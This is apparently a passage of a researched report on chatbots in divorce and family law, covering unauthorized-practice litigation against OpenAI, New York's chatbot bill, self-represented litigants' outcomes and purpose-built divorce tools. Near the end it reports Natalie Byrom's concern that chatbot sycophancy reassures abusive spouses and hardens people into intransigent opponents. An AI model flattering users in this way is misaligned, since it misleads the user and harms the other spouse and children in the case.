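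The abuse-of-process claim could matter more to family courts. As the National Law Review points out, the judge could decide it without ruling on whether AI can practise law. Nippon argues that Dela Torre, who had reported problems with both hands, could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. If that argument succeeded, a wife facing 145 AI-written motions might be able to recover her costs from the chatbot company when her husband has no money. But Nippon must also connect OpenAI to the improper purpose, and a company that supplies drafting software to millions of people does not normally share their motives.

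A ruling would affect many other cases. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of self-represented litigants' filings.

### New York's bill

New York legislators have proposed a more direct rule, but the version that got most of the press attention in March 2026 is no longer current. That version barred chatbots from giving any "substantive" response or advice that would be unauthorized practice if a human gave it. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could have sued for actual losses, and that a notice saying the chatbot wasn't human would not have been a defense.

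The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* objected that a company could be liable even if its chatbot had never claimed to be a lawyer, and asked the sponsors to target impersonation instead. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that courts would have to guess where information ended and professional practice began. The husband's question about the range of support is an example of this difficulty.

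The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which its sponsors narrowed on May 26, would prohibit a company from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious lawyer, or a member of certain other professions, in a way that would be illegal for a person. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill no longer gives users an express right to sue, although its title still refers to "liability for damages".

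The company would therefore probably not be liable under the bill if its chatbot told the husband to reject an offer, provided the chatbot didn't pose as a lawyer. Liability is harder to judge when a user tells the chatbot to act as a senior family solicitor, as one did in JUSTICE's study. The bill excuses the company if a user intentionally gets around its terms or safeguards, but someone may request that role because they expect a better answer. If the chatbot then says "as your solicitor, I advise", the company might not be excused.

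The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, with no floor vote recorded, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. The legislature adjourned that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The bill will lapse when the two-year session ends this month unless both houses pass it first.

### Action by regulators

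The Law Society of Ontario does not appear to have taken any public action against the maker of a general chatbot. It can prosecute unlicensed practice, but a case against a foreign company whose software answers questions on every subject would be much harder than one against a local person selling separation agreements. In 2021 the Law Society opened a pilot program that let approved companies offer technology-based legal services to the public under its supervision. Such a program lets a regulator require safeguards, but only from companies that apply.

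In 2025, England's solicitors' regulator authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help recover small debts. Named solicitors are responsible for its work, and it must carry insurance. Clients of a divorce service built the same way would have someone to sue over errors, while ChatGPT's terms are designed to prevent such claims.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the order finalized in 2025 restricts its claims that its service matches a human professional. The case was about advertising, so it is little help to someone who relied on a chatbot that carried a disclaimer.

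### Protecting clients or protecting fees

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez, the New York bill's sponsor, points out that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient sick is criminally liable, and argues for holding chatbots to the same standard. There is also a case for restricting chatbots that don't pose as anyone. Most clients can't check the advice they get, so bad advisers won't necessarily lose customers. Some errors also harm the opposing spouse, who didn't choose the adviser.

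However, a ban on unlicensed advice also covers correct advice. If ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that the lawyer was right and the settlement was final, that would have been legal advice under the Illinois definition, as was the answer Nippon complains about. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* accepts this consequence, arguing that the line is "not about accuracy" and that OpenAI should have built a system that refuses to cross it. But for a client about to reject a fair offer, a refusal might be worse than a sensible warning.

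Critics think the restriction protects lawyers' income, and there is some historical support for their view. Kalish writes that many American states once let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire opened the profession to every citizen over 21 in 1842. Illinois banned corporate legal services in 1917, after companies began competing with lawyers for routine work.

A rule that benefits lawyers can still benefit clients, and the insured negligence claim is an advantage that chatbot users don't have. Not all lawyers want the broadest ban. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee backed the earlier bill but asked legislators to start with professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most directly at stake. Opponents also have a financial interest. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed the bill, represents over 1,200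 technology companies, according to Clark's *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026).

England suggests that a country can leave advice unreserved without its legal system falling apart, although nobody seems to have compared how divorcing couples fare under the two approaches. A compromise would let chatbots answer but stop companies from disclaiming all responsibility for serious errors. The difficulty is the price. If one divorce answer in 1,000 caused a $10,000 loss that the company had to cover, the expected cost would be

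0.001 × $10,000 = $10 per answer

That is half of a $20 monthly subscription. A company facing that cost might improve its answers or buy insurance, but it might also stop answering divorce questions, including those from people who have no lawyer.

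## People who have no lawyer

Most complaints about chatbots come from lawyers with paying clients, but many people in family courts have no lawyer. The usual defense of chatbots is that, for these people, imperfect help is better than none. That argument assumes that they would otherwise get no help, that the chatbot's answers are usually right, that someone will catch the errors in time, and that the other spouse isn't harmed by them.

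### How many people go without

The most current figures come from England, where neither side had legal support in 49% of private family cases between January and March 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Slight improvement in public family law resolution* (2026). Private cases are disputes between individuals, mostly separated parents, rather than cases that a local authority brings to protect a child. Today's Family Lawyer's *Litigants in person in family courts* puts the share at 13% in 2013 and 39% in 2024, when both sides had a lawyer in only 19% of cases. It attributes the rise to restrictions on legal aid, which now covers little in these disputes except domestic or child abuse, and has a strict means test. The rise since 2024 is recent enough for chatbots to have contributed, but the court statistics don't record who used one.

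Canadian figures are older and less precise. Justice Canada estimated from 2012 data that 40% to 57% of people represented themselves at family court appearances, and that the share was higher at filing. *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada*, an opinion piece in National Magazine, puts the share as high as 80% "by some counts". No current percentage for Ontario alone seems to be public, and the US has no current national figure for family cases.

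There also seems to be no official average cost for a contested divorce. According to the National Magazine piece, disputes over children or property routinely cost tens of thousands of dollars, even when they don't get close to a trial. At the C$600 hourly rate assumed earlier, C$30,000 pays for 50 hours of a lawyer's time.

### Whether they would otherwise get no help

Few people without a lawyer rely on a chatbot alone; only 6% of the chatbot users in JUSTICE's British survey did. But free help is limited. According to Parallel Parliament's *Family Proceedings*, the British government gave over £6 million in 2025–26 to organizations that offer legal help, including the self-help website Advicenow. The Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 270,474 new family cases in 2025. Even if all the money went to those cases, it would come to about £22 each.

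Hilborne reports Natalie Byrom's warning that people who search with general AI tools may stop finding the reliable free guidance that charities and public bodies have spent decades building. But a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which a printed guide can't.

The larger worry is that chatbots replace lawyers as well as silence. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a person who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Going alone is the best choice if the claim is worth more than

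cost of drafting ÷ chance of winning alone

and less than

(lawyer's fee − cost of drafting) ÷ (chance with a lawyer − chance alone)

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person without one wins 50% of the time and puts $3,000 worth of effort into the documents. Going alone is then the best choice for claims worth between $6,000 and about $23,300. If a chatbot halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $3,000 and about $28,300. The usual defense of chatbots applies to people with claims worth $3,000 to $6,000, who would otherwise have done nothing. But people with claims worth about $23,300 to $28,300 would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

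Those people are still better off in the model, because it assumes they know their chances of winning. Suppose the chatbot persuades someone with an $80,000 claim that they have a 70% chance of winning alone. They would give up the lawyer, which would save them $8,500 in fees and effort but reduce their expected winnings by $24,000 (30% of $80,000).

Researchers have looked at American federal courts, which keep good records but don't handle divorces, to see which group is larger. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party had been about 11% for two decades and reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. According to newer counts from the same researchers, in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), self-represented people filed about 23,000 lawsuits a year between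 2005 and 2022, then 41,490 in 2025 and another 29,323 by May 2026.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, since everyone got access to chatbots at once. Zhang and two colleagues came closer to proving it by using prisoners, who mostly can't use chatbots, as a comparison group. Across 89 districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. Zhang and both colleagues work for micro1, an AI company, but the other studies also found the underlying rise.

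Most of the new filers do not seem to be people who would otherwise have used a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that, on average, self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. Even if all the lost represented cases became self-represented ones, they would account for less than half of the increase. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the new filers were not mainly the poorest people. But many people who earn too much for a waiver still can't afford a lawyer.

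Divorce could follow a different pattern from consumer complaints, which people can drop. A spouse whose partner has filed for divorce has to respond or risk a judgment without being heard. More of the people asking chatbots about divorce may therefore be choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer, or between a chatbot and handling the case without help.

### Whether the answers help them

The accuracy tests described earlier found that current models do well on general legal questions and worse on work that resembles a real case. Those tests don't show whether a person gets a better result with a chatbot than without one.

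In federal data, Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes barely changed among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% before chatbots and 63% after, and settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%. Clear wins stayed below 1%. But because there were many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. There were about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement.

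Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI writing in the complaints, such as sentences of unusually similar length and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that did not use a court's template, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with strong signs of AI and 53.6% of the rest. The AI-flagged complaints did contain more legal citations, 6.01 per 1,000 words against 4.40.

This doesn't show that using a chatbot hurts a case. People who paste in unedited chatbot text may have weaker cases to begin with, and the comparison group surely includes people who used a chatbot more carefully. The comparison of win rates is also very weak, because only 47 of the AI-flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, and the plaintiff won about three of those.

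Zhong, a self-represented litigant who speaks English as a second language, calls AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* and has had some early success. Translation alone might allow a parent who can't follow a court form in English to respond before the deadline.

### Whether anyone catches the errors

People without a lawyer usually have only the other side and the judge to catch a chatbot's mistakes, so errors that hurt only the user are the least likely to be noticed. An opposing lawyer will point out an invented case but has no reason to mention that the user forgot to claim a share of a pension.

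A judge might notice, but often has little chance to. An Ontario couple can sign a separation agreement that no judge reads. Even in court, a person can agree to something harmful. The Australian lawyer quoted in Lawyers Weekly's *DIY justice* has seen self-represented people miss time limits and consent to orders they didn't fully understand.

Time limits are especially dangerous because people can miss one without noticing. An Ontario spouse normally has to apply for a property payment within six years of separation or two years of the divorce, whichever comes first. Someone who uses a chatbot to complete a simple divorce and leaves the property for later may not know that the divorce can shorten the deadline. Mistakes about ongoing support are easier to correct because many of these cases stay open from one year to the next. Statistics Canada reports that 81% of active family cases with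 support issues in 2024/25 had carried over from an earlier year.

A family barrister's blog post, Pink Tape's *Lawyer v AI [2025] PT (Fam)* (2025), warns people without a lawyer that AI can give them "false confidence", but doesn't tell them to avoid it. Judging whether a real case supports a point takes legal training. For English cases, the post suggests the simpler approach of reading section 1 of the Children Act 1989, or section 25 of the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973 for finances, and applying it to the family's own facts.

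The barrister is most concerned about witness statements, which are evidence in the witness's own words, signed as true. If a chatbot rewrites a parent's statement, the parent may have to answer questions about phrases they would never use, and the judge may doubt the whole account, which would do much more damage than a few spelling mistakes.

### What it costs the other spouse

The man who filed 145 motions is an extreme case, but ordinary cases have also become busier. Shah and Levy counted the entries on the court's record in the first 180 days of each self-represented case. The average rose from 16.9 before chatbots to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. If the other side's lawyer spent half an hour on each extra entry at US$300 an hour, the cost would be

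6.4 × 0.5 hours × US$300 = US$960

The number of entries also rose from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides had lawyers, so self-represented people are not the only ones producing more paperwork.

*GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian judges find self-represented people's filings cleaner but longer, and have to verify more of what they read. Cleaner filings also help the other spouse. Long before chatbots, people without lawyers were missing deadlines and filling in forms wrongly, and the other spouse paid for the delay. In Canadian Lawyer's *Overhauling the family justice system in Canada*, a lawyer complains that judges increasingly decline to order self-represented people to pay costs, even when their mistakes force a paying client to get a new court date. A chatbot that helped someone file the right form on time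 would save both spouses money.

The harm is much more serious if one spouse is abusive. Byrom warns that chatbots may reassure abusers that they are right while helping them produce convincing court documents in bulk. Byrom also fears that sycophancy will turn people who began in good faith into "intransigent" opponents. Experiments on sycophancy make this plausible, but nobody has measured it in family court.

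The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing is much stronger for someone who can't get a lawyer, asks for an explanation of a form and checks the answer against an official guide than for someone who could afford an hour of legal advice but uses a chatbot to decide whether to sign away a pension.

### Simple and complicated divorces

The kind of divorce matters as much as the kind of user. In the federal data, self-representation rose mostly in cases such as consumer credit and civil rights disputes, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and hardly changed in patent and securities cases. Divorces also range from those that are mostly paperwork to those that mostly require judgment.

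| Divorce | Reasonable use of a chatbot | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree, no children, little property | Explaining the steps and forms | The court rejects a form and the couple must correct it |
| One spouse has a pension | Explaining why it needs a valuation | The other gives up a share without knowing its value |
| One spouse owns a business | Listing the records to ask for | Income or value goes uncounted |
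| Dispute over children | Making a timeline, preparing questions | A poor temporary arrangement lasts, or a statement sounds false |
| Violence or threats | Finding a helpline or legal aid, on a safe device | The abuser finds the chat, or the advice leads to unsafe contact |

In the simplest divorces, most mistakes delay the divorce by a few weeks. The risk is much greater when someone is about to give up a right permanently, because a final property settlement is hard to reopen. Suppose one Ontario spouse's pension grew by C$200,000 during the marriage and the second spouse's property didn't grow in value. If the chatbot's questions don't cover the pension, the second spouse could lose C$100,000.

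Relying on a chatbot is also riskier when the facts are disputed. Legal Reader points out that contested custody and complex finances can lead to hearings, where a chatbot can't present the case. The barrister at Pink Tape says that a parent who files a polished document they don't understand won't know how to adjust it when the evidence turns out differently.

Someone facing violence should ask about legal aid before anything else, because abuse is one of the few grounds on which it still covers private family cases in England. A chatbot that drafts an excellent statement but never mentions legal aid may be worse for them than calling a helpline.

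### Help between a chatbot and a full-time lawyer

Many people can get some human help without paying a lawyer to handle a whole case. Ontario's family courts have information centers that explain procedure for free, and separating couples who go to court there must attend an information session. Pink Tape directs English readers to Advicenow's guides, to Rights of Women and to Advocate, a charity that finds barristers who work for free. These services can't take every case, and court staff won't tell people what to ask for.

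Legal Aid NSW, a public body in Australia, wrote *Using AI in family law* for people who have no lawyer, and accepts that they will use chatbots. It gives much the same warnings as private lawyers about foreign law, invented cases and costs orders, but it has no fees to lose if people use chatbots instead of lawyers.

Another option is to hire a limited-scope lawyer for a single task, such as reviewing an agreement or preparing someone for a hearing. English firms call this "unbundled" work. Anthony Gold's *Risks of using AI platforms like ChatGPT in UK family law cases* promotes the firm's own unbundled service, so its warning is partly an advertisement, but such work can still be worth the fee. With C$100,000 of pension money at stake, an hour's review at C$600 is worth paying for if it has more than a 0.6% chance of preventing the loss.

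Mediation suits couples who are willing to negotiate and can do so safely. The Family Mediation Council promotes it as usually cheaper and quicker than court. For 2026–27, the British government has continued a voucher scheme that helps pay for it. But legal aid rates for mediators have not risen for 25 years, and according to research the council commissioned, low-income families may soon be unable to get legally aided mediation. For couples who can't agree, Ontario's Superior Court has tested a quicker, less formal process in which a judge helps them negotiate and then decides whatever they can't settle.

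In November 2026 the Family Mediation Council publicly warned separating couples "not to rely on AI chatbots for life-changing decisions" (*FMC News Releases*). Mediators compete with chatbots for the same couples, so the council has an interest in saying this. Its focus on life-changing decisions is still reasonable, because a decision to accept an offer or move a child is much harder to reverse than a misunderstanding about a form.

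### Tools built for divorce

A company or public body can also build a tool that does less than ChatGPT but is safer. It can ask every user the same questions, so that nobody forgets to mention a pension. In the earlier example, a compulsory question about company profits would have revealed the husband's missing $100,000. The designer can also restrict the tool to one province's law and to sources that a lawyer has checked, and make it stop and refer the user to a person if the user mentions violence or a business. Each restriction prevents some errors, but some users may go back to ChatGPT when the tool doesn't answer their questions.

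The best-known public example is Australia's amica. The University of Newcastle's *People are using artificial intelligence to help sort out their divorce*, written during the pandemic, describes it as a government-backed app that suggests how to split property and helps couples make parenting arrangements. A suggested split could give a cooperative couple a neutral place to start. But if the app bases its suggestions on what similar couples have agreed, it will repeat any unfairness in those agreements.

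Other tools avoid legal predictions. The British charity Relate used government money to build a set of tools to help separated parents communicate. *AI tools to support co-parent communication* (Relate, 2025) lists language analysis and child-focused advice among their features. In the US, Hello Divorce sells help with divorce paperwork and has its own assistant.

There is hardly any public evidence that these tools lead to fairer or cheaper divorces. The British market is also small. The LawtechUK tracker, an industry list, includes eight companies under family law, and Byrom judged that only three of them plausibly offer to resolve disputes. None of the eight falls under legal services regulation, and the competition authority has opened an investigation into one over concerns that it misled consumers.

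No published trial seems to have compared how family cases end with and without AI help, in either a legal aid office or a court self-help center. Legal Futures' *“No vision” on use of AI by family justice system* reports that researchers can't study how AI affects people without lawyers unless the courts record who used it. A self-help center could avoid this problem by offering a tool to half of its visitors at random, giving the rest its usual guides, and comparing the two groups' orders, costs and missed deadlines a year later.
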